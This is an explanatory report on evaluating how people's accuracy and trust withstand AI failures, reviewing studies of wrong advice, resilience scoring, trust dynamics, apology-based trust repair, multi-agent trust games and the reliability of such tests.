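| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, less accurate | 87.1% | 50.2% | 36.9 points |
| Slow, more accurate | 90.3% | 61.1% | 29.2 points |

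The paper calls the wrong advice "deception" and attributes the 50.2% score to "blind compliance". "Blind compliance" is too strong, because anyone who blindly followed wrong advice would have scored 0%. There were only two possible answers, so this score means participants resisted the fast assistant's errors about half the time.

These figures measure functional resilience, not trust. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions, and the researchers inferred the role of trust from the participants' behavior. Every condition included an assistant, so we don't know how many of the objects participants would have misjudged without one.

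It is also unclear whether speed caused the difference between the two assistants, because they differed in accuracy too. The slow assistant was more accurate, which if anything gave people more reason to follow it, yet they resisted its errors more often. Having time to form a view first may well have helped them. But some may have pressed the button before the slow advice arrived, and so had nothing to resist. Testing a fast and a slow version at each level of accuracy, and separating the answers given before the advice appeared, would settle most of this.

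The paper's account of the workload is also inconsistent. In one place the poor visibility is fixed throughout, and in another the blocks alternate between low and high workload. The results therefore can't show how much workload contributed.

With 17 participants, the averages are imprecise. If individual scores under wrong advice had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible, the 95% confidence interval around each average would extend about ten points either way. The comparison between assistants may be more precise, since the same people used both. But each person saw only about 150 objects with each assistant, so the slow one would have been wrong on about 15. If those were easy to recognise, the assistant's speed would have had little to do with the result.

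Baker and colleagues also combined the participants' answers into simulated teams of up to eight people. When the assistant was wrong, eight-person teams reached 74.1% accuracy with the fast version and 100.0% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues cite more than 11.7 million simulated decisions to support statistical confidence, but these all reuse answers from the same 17 people, who never worked together. The perfect score is also surprising, because eight people who were each right 61.1% of the time and made their mistakes independently would reach a correct majority in only about 73% of cases if ties were broken at random. The simulation weighted answers by response time, which may account for some of the difference.

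Participants in this experiment did much worse when the assistant was wrong, and on average they did worst with the fast, less accurate assistant. That is a good reason to include immediate advice in a stress test for hurried work. But the experiment was too small to estimate how often real drone crews would fail, and the participants didn't have to fly the drone while they made their decisions.

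### When information changes on its way to the person

The first three kinds of stressor act on one person using one AI. In an organisation, many people see the AI's output only through a colleague's summary, which may leave out how uncertain the AI was or that an AI was involved.

Suppose software marks a scan as "possibly suspicious, low confidence", and such marks are right 70% of the time. A junior doctor writes "suspicious area, left side" in the patient's notes. A senior radiologist reads the note and assumes it is the junior's own finding, which she expects to be right 85% of the time. She then opens the software, sees the same mark, and treats it as confirmation.

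If she had no view beforehand and treats the two as independent, the combined odds are (0.70 ÷ 0.30) × (0.85 ÷ 0.15), or about 13 to 1, so she will be about 93% sure that the area is suspicious. But there is only one piece of evidence, and it justifies 70% confidence. Kong and colleagues modelled this double-counting, but here she can't see the overlap unless she asks the junior doctor where the finding came from.

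Her trust in the software may be well calibrated throughout, so asking her to rate it would miss the problem. The evaluator should ask how much she trusts the note, what she thinks it is based on, and whether she would act on it. They should also record whether she tries to find the original output. If she can't trace the claim to that output, she should trust it less and look at the scan again before relying on it.

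To apply this stressor, an evaluator can keep the claim in a note the same and vary whether the note includes the claim's source and stated uncertainty. One group might receive both, others only one, and the last group neither. The evaluator can write the notes, which gives every participant the same wording, or have real participants pass the information along. The second method is more realistic but harder to control, since one person might leave out the uncertainty and another might exaggerate it. A sensible approach is to have a few people pass messages along, see what they tend to leave out, and then write standard notes with the same omissions.

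The test should include both true and false versions of the claim. If every untraceable note were wrong, participants could do well by ignoring all of them, but doing the same at work would mean discarding a lot of sound advice from colleagues.

### Deceiving participants and debriefing them

Most of these tests involve some deception, because warning people that the AI is about to fail would change the behaviour the evaluator wants to observe. The amount varies. Baker and colleagues told participants that the assistant wasn't perfect and that they should make the final decision themselves, but didn't say which of its classifications were wrong. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, radiologists believed that the simulated suggestions came from a real AI product. The first approach is less deceptive, and an evaluator should have a specific reason for going further. If it's unclear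 whether a general warning would weaken the test, a small pilot can compare people who received it with people who didn't.

Both Baker and colleagues and Fan and colleagues obtained ethics committee approval. Fan and colleagues list temporary miscalibration of participants' trust as one possible harm, and kept participants' exposure short. The content can also harm participants, because someone who reads 30 convincing defences of wrong answers, some about health, may go home believing several of them.

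Debriefing should therefore correct specific beliefs, not just tell participants that the AI was sometimes wrong. They need to know which answers were wrong, what the right ones are, why the evaluator concealed the errors, and whether they can still withdraw their data. Baker and colleagues debriefed participants at the end of each session, which is the right time because people may otherwise act on the wrong answers.

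Professionals who use the same system at work need extra safeguards. A radiologist who has spent an hour with a deliberately degraded copy of her hospital's software may trust the real one less the next morning, so the test could cause the under-trust it was meant to detect. The evaluator should tell her plainly that the errors were artificial and show her how the real system performs on the same scans. The evaluator should also use past cases, so that no patient's treatment depends on false advice, and get her agreement before sharing her individual scores with her managers.

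Once a debriefing tells people that an evaluator tampered with the advice, they are likely to look for tricks in the next test, and may do better than they would on an ordinary day. An organisation that repeats the test every year will need new participants, or enough sessions with no stressor that participants can't score well just by being suspicious.

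## Measuring loss and recovery over time

Suppose two radiologists read scans with 80% accuracy until their software begins to fail, and both drop to 50%. One is back at 80% ten scans later, while the other stays at 50%. Their lowest scores are the same, so an evaluator also has to measure how long each loss lasts. Liu's Resilience Stress Test combines the depth and duration of a loss in one score. The score is based on task performance, so it measures functional resilience. Trust has to be analyzed separately, because either accuracy or trust in the AI can recover without the other.

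### Scoring a loss of performance

The evaluator begins by choosing what should survive the failure, such as accuracy or the number of cases completed. They then divide performance in each period after the AI gets worse (q) by performance before it got worse (q₀):

p = q ÷ q₀

A p of 0.8 means that someone is performing at 80% of their earlier level. Three scores summarise the periods after the change:

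D = 1 − the lowest p

L = the average of (1 − p)

FR = 1 − L

D is the deepest loss, L is the accumulated loss, and FR is the share of the function that the person preserved. Any period in which someone does better than before counts as zero loss, so good periods can't make up for bad ones.

Over five equal periods, one person might drop to half their earlier performance for one period and then recover completely, while another stays at half throughout. Both have a D of 0.5, but the first has an FR of 0.90 and the second an FR of 0.50. An evaluator can also report how long recovery takes. Liu defines recovery as the earliest lasting return to a chosen share of the baseline, such as 90%.

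Liu tried these measures on five public datasets covering 1,074 people and collected no new data. Liu also inspected the datasets while developing the method, so the results show how the measures behave on real decisions but don't independently confirm that the method works.

### A chess AI that gets worse

The best test of the measures is a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, in which 100 people each completed 30 trials with advice from an AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20 for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

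The table shows how often the first group's final choice was a good move:

| Trials | Good moves (q) | Share of baseline (p) | Loss (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 (baseline) | 0.696 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 21–25 | 0.208 | 0.299 | 0.701 |
| 26–30 | 0.328 | 0.471 | 0.529 |

The deepest loss is 0.701. The accumulated loss is the average of 0.701 and 0.529, or 0.615, which gives an FR of 0.385 (95% confidence interval 0.322 to 0.455). The group therefore kept 38.5% of its earlier performance.

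Participants had begun to adapt by the end, as their success rate rose by 12 percentage points between the two later periods (confidence interval about 5 to 19 points). But only four (8.3%) of the 48 people whose individual scores Liu normalised got back to 90% of their own baseline. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the others would have recovered with more practice.

Participants also chose a move before seeing each suggestion. These first choices showed no comparable decline (p = 0.67), so tiredness or harder positions are unlikely to have caused the drop.

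D and FR are less reliable for individuals than for groups, because chance alone can look like a loss. If a player's true success rate stays at 70% despite the AI's failure, and we know the player's baseline exactly, chance would still produce an average D of about 0.21 and an average FR of about 0.88 with two periods of five trials each. The problem is small in the chess data, where the real loss was large and the average individual FR (0.381) was close to the group's. With milder failures, an evaluator should average the group's performance before calculating the scores, or include a comparison group whose AI doesn't change.

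### The choice of baseline

Someone who copied every suggestion after the change would have been right about 20% of the time, close to the participants' score of 0.208. This suggests that many of them kept following the AI. But very weak players who ignored the AI would have scored about the same. Liu reports that participants' first choices stayed fairly stable but doesn't report how often those choices were right, so we can't tell how much of the loss was harm from following the AI.

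The baseline of 0.696 is a problem because it already includes the AI's help. Suppose a player finds a good move 45% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a working AI. When the AI fails, she notices at once and stops relying on it. Her success rate falls to 45%, which is 64% of her baseline. Liu's formula gives her a loss of 36%, although she responded as well as possible and the AI did her no harm.

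Unaided performance is therefore needed as a second reference. It splits the drop into two parts:

Total drop = (assisted − unaided) + (unaided − after failure)

The first bracket is the help that the person no longer gets, and the second is the harm from bad advice. The table compares our player with two others:

| Player | Unaided | With working AI | After failure | Share of assisted baseline | Share of unaided performance |
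|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops relying at once | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% | 100% |
| Keeps following the AI | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 29% | 44% |
| Stronger player, partly misled | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% | 69% |

The player who stops relying on the AI at once and the stronger player get the same score against the assisted baseline, but bad advice lowered the stronger player's performance by 20 percentage points and did not lower the other's. They need different remedies, since the stronger player could do better by resisting the advice, while the other needs more skill or a working AI.

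Liu's protocol allows either unaided performance or stable performance before the failure as the baseline. It is better to report both, because using only unaided performance would also be a mistake. If a hospital has planned its staffing around 70% accuracy and accuracy falls to 45%, it has a problem even if its doctors are doing as well as they can. A score of 100% against the unaided baseline would hide that problem.

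Even a choice between two assisted baselines changes the result. When Liu used trials 1–20 instead of trials 11–20, the chess FR rose from 0.385 to 0.443. Behaviour after the failure was the same in both calculations, so the rise came from the longer baseline's lower average, about 0.61.

The unaided score should come from comparable cases at a similar point in the session. First answers, such as those in the chess experiment, are convenient but may understate what people can do, because someone who knows advice is coming may not try very hard. Bad advice then looks less harmful than it is. Using a separate group that never uses the AI avoids this problem.

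### Single pieces of wrong advice

Many AI systems don't get worse all at once, but give an occasional wrong answer among mostly right ones. For these cases, Liu compares each person's answers before and after they see the wrong advice:

B⁻ = share of initial answers that are correct when the advice is wrong

CP⁻ = share of final answers that are correct when the advice is wrong

Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻

CP⁻ is the same quantity as s in the earlier formula for team accuracy. B⁻ adds the unaided reference, and a negative Δ⁻ means that people did worse after seeing the advice. Liu calculated all three for three of the datasets:

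| Task | People | B⁻ | CP⁻ | Δ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements about art | 244 | 0.512 | 0.340 | −0.172 |
| Dermatology | 223 | 0.510 | 0.439 | −0.071 |
| Trip planning | 258 | 0.473 | 0.457 | −0.016 |

Wrong advice did more than twice as much damage in the art task as in dermatology, although both groups started at about 51%. The dermatologists averaged 15.5 years' experience, while the art participants weren't experts. Expertise may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't establish that.

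The dermatologists also made less use of good advice than the art participants (an average RAIR of 0.10, compared with 0.31), and they rejected wrong advice more often (an average RSR of 0.85, compared with 0.67). In the art task, people who were better at rejecting wrong advice tended to be worse at accepting right advice (a correlation of −0.42). Some of what looks like resilience is therefore probably the general reluctance to follow AI advice that Liu warns about.

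Resilience and reliance overlap heavily in Liu's results, although Liu presents them as distinct. If people who start with a wrong answer rarely correct it after seeing wrong advice, CP⁻ is roughly B⁻ × RSR. This gives 0.34 for art and 0.43 for dermatology, almost exactly what Liu found. In tasks like these, CP⁻ adds little for an evaluator who already reports RSR and initial accuracy.

The trip-planning data show why initial accuracy matters. The experiment used six versions of the task, combining three levels of complexity with two kinds of uncertainty. When the advice was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% in one version to 72% in another. Participants' initial accuracy varied in much the same way, and the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant once Liu adjusted for it (p = 0.119). The results therefore don't establish that complexity makes people more vulnerable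 to bad advice, though a smaller effect remains possible. On average, wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

In the fifth dataset, 249 people solved logical-reasoning problems in two batches, and some received a tutorial in between. Among those who took the tutorial and had initially misjudged their performance, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14, but their final accuracy when given wrong advice didn't improve. Liu estimates the tutorial's effect on that accuracy, across everyone who took it, at −1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0), so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

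This shows that people can learn to estimate their own scores more accurately without getting better at resisting bad advice. Liu calls this better calibration, but it doesn't measure people's trust in the AI, so it doesn't show that improving the calibration of trust would be useless. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance, because people with unusually large errors on one occasion tend to have smaller errors on the next.

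### How experience slows changes in trust

The same before-and-after approach works for trust ratings, but their interpretation depends on how much experience people have had with the AI. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Here, α is a running total of the evidence in the robot's favour and β is the total against it. The model's prediction of trust is the mean of the distribution:

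Trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed success weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed failure weight to β. These weights differ from person to person. The earlier calculation about a radiologist whose software makes its first error used the same model with both weights equal to 1.

Now suppose that α and β both start at 1, and that a failure counts twice as much as a success. As before, one failure matters less after a long run of successes:

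| Successes so far | Trust before the failure | Trust after one failure | Failures in a row needed to bring trust below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 26 |

Measured by trust persistence, the experienced user looks much more robust, because she keeps 96% of her trust after one failure while the new user keeps 78%. She is right to keep it if the failure was a rare accident. But if the software has broken and is now always wrong, her trust level will still be 0.5 after 25 consecutive errors. A test that stopped after one or two failures could not distinguish this slowness to change from good judgement.

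A real person would probably notice long before the 26th error. Guo and Yang's model assumes that the robot's reliability is constant, so old evidence counts as much as new evidence. If the experienced user instead reduced the weight of every past case by 10% with each new one, four failures in a row would bring her trust below 0.5. But a single chance error would then cut her trust from almost 1 to 0.82. People who adapt quickly to real declines will also tend to overreact to chance errors, unless they have some other way to tell the two apart.

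An evaluator can measure this inertia by giving one group a short run of good advice and another a long run, then exposing both to the same decline in advice quality. Most experiments last an hour or two, so they may overestimate how quickly staff who have used a system for years will lose trust in it.

The model also predicts where trust will settle if the robot's reliability, r, stays the same:

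Long-run trust = (r × success weight) ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

This equals r at every level of reliability only if the two weights are equal. When failures count twice as much as successes, trust in a robot that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.82, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 0.54. The user's trust would be too low in both cases. If reliability fell from 90% to 70%, the user would eventually overreact, losing 28 points of trust over a 20-point decline.

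Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each worked with four simulated drones. Participants steered with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, helped by alerts that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned from the other participants' data, the person's first 10 ratings, and one more rating every 10 trials. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 points for two older models. For most people, the estimated failure weight was larger than the success weight.

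The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust swung widely from trial to trial, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout. Someone with almost no trust has little to lose, so we would learn little by measuring whether it persists. A group average would hide both patterns, so evaluators should also look at individual trajectories.

The test conditions were also favourable, because participants found out immediately whether each alert was right and the drones' reliability never changed. The model's success is therefore weak evidence of how people respond when a system gets worse, or when they learn about errors weeks later.

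### Why total losses of trust can be smaller than gains

Even when a failure affects trust more than a success does, people can gain more trust than they lose if failures are rare. For example, if each failure lowers trust by 1.5 points and each success raises it by one, ten failures and 90 successes produce a total loss of 15 points and a total gain of 90, a loss-to-gain ratio of only 0.17.

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, examined this ratio in simulated teams. Kalluri set the effect of a failure at 1.5 times that of a success and varied the robots' reliability. The table compares the results with what we would expect if successes and failures were the only influences on trust:

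| Robot reliability | Expected ratio of loss to gain | Ratio in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.13 |

As expected, the ratio fell as failures became rarer. But it stayed below 1 even when the robots failed 70% of the time, so the simulated people must have been gaining trust from something other than success. The most likely source is the robots' messages to nearby teammates, which could also raise trust. Kalluri suggests that losses needn't outweigh gains as long as there are still such ways to rebuild trust. In this simulation, they seem to have raised trust enough to hide very poor performance.

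The final trust levels in the simulation mostly reflect the starting levels. Kalluri started trust at 70 out of 100 with robots that were 40% reliable. With robots that were 90% reliable, trust started at 20 to represent a team with bad past experiences. Average trust rose by about three points with the unreliable robots, to 73, and by about 18 with the reliable ones, to 38. Comparing only the final levels would wrongly suggest that people trust unreliable robots more.

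No people took part, so the results follow from the model's assumptions. Only four of the eight correlations that Kalluri compared with published research fell within the published ranges. To measure how harshly people in a real team judge failure, an evaluator should compare the average change in trust after one failure with the average change after one success, starting from similar levels of trust, rather than use the ratio of total loss to total gain.

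### When failures come close together

In Guo and Yang's model, the final level of trust depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, so two failures in a row have the same final effect as two failures weeks apart. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) found a different pattern among teams of AI models.

Four agents play a series of games in which they need a four-part password to escape. Each agent can solve one part. It can pay one coin to check another agent's part, or volunteer a complete password. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three of the agents are copies of the model under test, and Chen controls whether the fourth gives correct answers.

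Chen measures trust by how much less a model checks its teammates when it has memory of previous games than when it does not. This measures reliance rather than attitude. Comparing each model with its memoryless version accounts for some models checking more than others to begin with. With a teammate that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game without memory to 1.3 with it, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, from 6.2 to 5.7.

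After a teammate failed in two consecutive games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 57% of its checks on that teammate. When the two failures were four games apart, it spent 24%, about what we would expect if it checked every part equally often. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen concludes that clustered failures cause longer-lasting suspicion.

The evidence for this is mixed. The models made almost the same number of checks whether the failures were clustered or spread out (2.1 per game for Sonnet and 2.2 to 2.3 for Opus), so clustering changed whom they checked but not how much. The averages for the spread-out failures also include three games in which only one failure had occurred, which would make suspicion look weaker. Chen ran only ten series of games for each pattern of failures and five with the reliable teammate.

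We also cannot assume that people would behave the same way. This would be easy to test by keeping the number of errors the same and changing their spacing. Until someone runs that test, evaluators should report when the errors occurred as well as how many there were.

The coins that the agents kept also illustrate the baseline problem. The table compares average scores with a reliable teammate and with one that failed in the first three games:

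| Model | Reliable teammate | Three early failures | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 2.60 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.55 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 2.01 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.93 | 108% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in both conditions, but it kept the largest share of its score, which made it the most resilient model by that measure. It did so much checking, and volunteered so rarely, that it gained little from having a reliable teammate and so had little to lose. GPT-5.1 lost almost a third of its score but still had the highest score.

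### Trust and recovery in a team

In a team, recovery often depends on whether people can work together to correct the failing member. In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), Demir, McNeese and colleagues studied this with 22 teams that flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. In each team, a human navigator and a human photographer worked with a pilot they believed was autonomous but who was actually a trained experimenter following a script.

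The teams flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, a week or two apart. In every mission after the first, a display failed and, at a different time, the pilot gave false information or took the wrong action. Teams had about 400 seconds to solve each problem. Demir and colleagues scored recovery as the share of failures a team resolved, a simple measure of functional resilience.

Trust in the pilot fell between the first session and the second. The teams that recovered best from the pilot's errors tended to have moderate trust in it. This makes sense because the remedy was to keep sending the pilot correct information. People who trusted it too much might not notice the problem, and people who had given up on it might not bother to send it information. Trust in the pilot was not related to recovery from the display failures.

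However, the relationship was weak. Trust explained 12% of the variation in recovery from the pilot's errors, while patterns in how often team members messaged each other explained 28%. The analysis also treated the two members of a team, and their answers in both sessions, as independent observations. Because teammates shared the same failures and recovery score, the evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests.

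Demir and colleagues measured trust only after missions 4 and 10, so they could not establish whether moderate trust helped teams recover or recovery helped teams keep more of their trust. Asking one question about trust immediately before and after each failure would help distinguish these explanations.

### Whether repaired trust is deserved

Trust can also recover because the AI apologises. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. The robot delivered foam bricks in one task and counted them in the other. In each task, it first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

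Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage:

| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The size of the recovery depends on the baseline here too. Before participants had worked with the robot, their average trust was 65.3. In the delivery task, the apology therefore restored 44% of the trust lost since the robot's success, which was enough to return trust to its initial level.

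We can't be sure that the apology caused the increase in trust, since every participant received one. Some trust might have returned anyway because the disappointment faded or because participants guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The researchers could have measured how much trust returns without an apology by including a group that saw the robot fail and then waited equally long without receiving one.

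Ratings of the robot's warmth, such as how friendly and communicative it seemed, returned to the high 70s after the first apology and were higher than before the experiment. Ratings of its competence had reached the 70s when it succeeded, but recovered only to the low 60s. If the apology did cause the recovery, it mainly improved people's opinion of the robot's manner, although the failure had mainly damaged their belief that it could do the job.

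The repair partly succeeded if judged by whether trust persisted. It is much harder to defend as an improvement in calibration, because the robot did nothing between the two ratings to show that it would do better next time. The apology was scripted, so it didn't show that the robot could detect its mistakes. An apology that depended on such detection could arguably be useful evidence, since a robot that recognises its mistakes is safer than one that doesn't.

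Participants' willingness to use the robot again fell more after repeated failure than their trust ratings did. After one failure, 90% would have given it another chance at a similar task, but after two, only 63% would. Their final trust ratings were 65.2 in the first task and 61.0 in the second. An evaluator who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the second repair worked nearly as well as the first, and would have missed that many more people no longer wanted to use the robot.

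To find out whether an apology restores deserved trust, an evaluator can vary the apology and the robot's later performance separately. Half the participants continue with a robot that has been fixed and half with one that still fails, and half of each group receives an apology. Everyone then completes several more tasks and rates their trust again. Suppose that, without an apology, trust ends at 75 for the fixed robot and 55 for the faulty one, while with an apology it ends at 78 and 70. The apology has raised trust in both robots, but it has also cut the difference between them from 20 points to 8, so people have become worse at telling which robot deserves their trust.

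## Checking whether the score is valid

Suppose an evaluator finds that an apology cuts the difference in trust between a working robot and a faulty one from 20 points to 8. The change could be a real effect, or it could be due to the small number of failures in the test or the particular people who took part. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test takers. It distinguishes this from validity, which is whether the test measures the right thing. A score can be reliable without being valid, for example if it consistently measures how little people use the AI. Most of the examples here concern functional resilience and calibration robustness, which both depend on knowing how the AI performed.

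### How many failures are enough

Evaluators often measure a team's response to failure as a proportion, such as the share of the AI's errors that people catch. The standard error shows how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. It depends on the proportion (p) and the number of failures (n):

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a team catches about half of the AI's errors, the standard error of its measured catch rate is about 0.22 when the test includes five errors and 0.05 when it includes 100. In more than a third of five-error tests, that team would catch either at most one error or at least four.

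Comparisons between teams are also unreliable when each team sees only a few errors. If one team's true catch rate is 70% and another's is 40%, the weaker team will match or beat the stronger one about a quarter of the time when each sees five errors. With 100 errors each, this would almost never happen.

An evaluator can discover such problems before recruiting anyone by simulating the experiment, as *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* recommends (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024). The paper argues that an experiment should at least have enough cases to distinguish a perfectly rational participant who sees the information under study from one who doesn't. A test that fails this check is unlikely to detect the smaller differences between real teams.

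Scoring individuals reliably takes even more failures. Suppose the true rates at which staff catch failures vary around 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Only about 17% of the variation in scores from a five-failure test would reflect real differences between people, compared with 81% for a 100-failure test. A manager who used the five-failure test to decide who needed training would be choosing people mostly by chance.

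The precision of the score also depends on how the evaluator spreads the failures across people. Under the same assumptions, showing 100 failures to one person would estimate the average for all staff with a standard error of about 11 points. Showing a different set of five to each of 20 people would reduce it to about five points. If all 20 people saw the same five failures, the result would depend heavily on which five the evaluator had picked. For example, if people catch 80% of one type of error and 20% of another, and the two types are equally common, the choice of five failures alone adds a standard error of about 13 points, and recruiting more people won't reduce it.

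### Why more failures make the test less realistic

The easiest way to get 100 failures is to make the AI fail more often. Twenty radiologists would each have to read 250 scans to see 100 failures between them if the software were wrong on 2% of scans, but only ten each if it were wrong on half. Such frequent errors would make the radiologists wary, so the test would no longer measure how people respond to rare errors from software they trust.

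Telling participants the software's normal accuracy can make the score less valid. Hullman and colleagues found experiments in which participants learned how accurate a model was on one set of data and then saw cases on which its accuracy was different. If participants also receive feedback, it contradicts the instructions. They may then look too trusting if they believe the instructions, or too sceptical if they believe the feedback.

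To check whether the extra failures matter, the evaluator can run the test at two error rates, such as 10% and 30%. If people catch about the same share of errors at both rates, the test with more errors is probably a fair substitute within that range. If they catch a larger share at 30%, that test probably overstates how well they handle rare errors. The errors should be equally difficult in both versions, or the comparison will have the same problem as the original test.

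### Repeating the test

Repeating a measurement is a standard way to check its reliability, but this works only if the thing being measured hasn't changed. The first time a person sees the AI fail, they learn something about it, so a second test measures someone who knows more than before.

Suppose a team catches 40% of errors in January and 60% in February. The rise could be due to chance, easier cases or learning. Testing a new group in February can help separate these explanations. If the new group scores close to 40%, the original team probably learned from the first test. If it scores close to 60%, the February cases were probably easier.

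Participants can also learn within a session. Hullman and colleagues point out that even a perfectly rational person would update their beliefs after each piece of feedback, so an evaluator has to judge a later decision by what the person could have known by then. People usually learn little from a single case, so experiments that rely on feedback alone need many cases before people's beliefs become reasonably stable.

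An evaluator who can't repeat the test can check whether its two halves agree. This involves scoring each person separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered failures and calculating the correlation between the two scores (r). Comparing the first half of the session with the second would be worse, because people may have learned in between. Each half contains only half the failures, so the evaluator then uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the whole test:

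Reliability of the whole test = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.30 between the halves gives a reliability of about 0.46. This reliability measures consistency within one session, so it can't show whether people would respond the same way next month.

Asking about trust may also change it. In the experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, a quick rating after each question had little effect on people's accuracy or reliance, but it may still have affected their trust. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants played a series of games with an "Offense AI" and a "Defense AI", and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5 after all the games were over. This avoided interrupting them, but one final rating can't show how trust changed after a particular failure.

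A compromise is to ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to rate their trust throughout the task, and to ask everyone at the end. If the two halves' average final ratings differ, the earlier questions probably affected trust.

### Errors in the answer key

A few mistakes in the answer key can badly distort a test of how people handle failure. Suppose an AI chooses between two answers and is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, but the key is wrong on a random 40 cases (4%). The AI will have been right on about 38 of these, and the test will wrongly count them as AI errors. The other two or so will be real errors that the test counts as correct. The test will therefore record about 86 AI errors, of which about 38 (44%) are good advice.

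A radiologist who followed all the good advice and rejected all the bad would appear to catch only 48 of the 86 errors, or 56%, but her measured accuracy over all 1,000 cases would still be 96%. Real failures are rare, so even a small number of false ones makes up a large share of the failure cases and distorts the catch rate much more than overall accuracy.

Human answer keys can be noisy even on questions that look easy. Discover Magazine's *Noise in the Machine* describes research that found substantial disagreement on commonsense questions. The researchers inferred that noise could account for 4% to 10% of a system's measured performance. This does not mean that 4% to 10% of the answers were wrong, but it is a reason to check the key before blaming users.

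The evaluator can find the false failures by rechecking only the 86 apparent failures instead of all 1,000 cases, but this would miss the two real failures that the key had hidden. The reviewers should not see the AI's answer first. *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, describes an experiment in which AI suggestions shifted people's labels towards the model's answers. When researchers later tested the same model against those labels, its performance seemed to improve.

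The article also describes a disagreement that rechecking would not settle, because two reviewers agree on what a chatbot wrote but not on what the answer was for. The chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct because the eligibility rules are accurate, and the other marks it wrong because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline.

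### When the decision has no settled answer

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol argue that disagreements of this kind limit where trust calibration makes sense. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in a trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter, and she takes it. But the path has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on wet ground and injures her head.

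The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but this doesn't settle whether she decided well. She could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind trust calibration that often fail in decisions like hers:

1. Someone knows which AI outputs are correct. A map can show which path is shorter, but the hiker can't find out in advance which one will lead to an injury.
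2. The benchmark is stable. In practice, people often form their preferences while deciding, and the AI may change their goals or beliefs. If the tool persuades the hiker that speed matters most, it has changed the standard by which she judges its advice.
3. The decision has a fixed frame, in which the options, goals and possible consequences are all known. A test that asks only whether the hiker accepts the left path leaves out the option of waiting.

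Benk and Sokol call decisions that meet such conditions "small-world" problems and those that don't "large-world" problems. They object to using trust calibration as a general-purpose standard, but they don't reject it for small-world problems or claim that trust is irrelevant elsewhere.

Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know their options, the possible states of the world and how the researchers will score each result. They also need to be able to judge how likely each state is.

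One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people use an AI to decide whether to book flights. Participants know that the AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose it is 80% accurate for both delayed and punctual flights. Its warnings of a delay are then right 80% of the time if half of all flights are delayed, but only about 31% of the time (0.08 ÷ 0.26) if 10% are. Participants can't tell whether to heed a warning without knowing how often flights are delayed, so it would be unfair to call their mistakes over-reliance.

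Participants also need to know the penalty for each kind of mistake. If a flight has a 40% chance of delay and both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, participants should book it. Hullman and colleagues also give a scoring rule with a heavier penalty for booking a delayed flight. Under that rule, participants should not book once the chance of delay exceeds about 36%, so booking this flight would be wrong.

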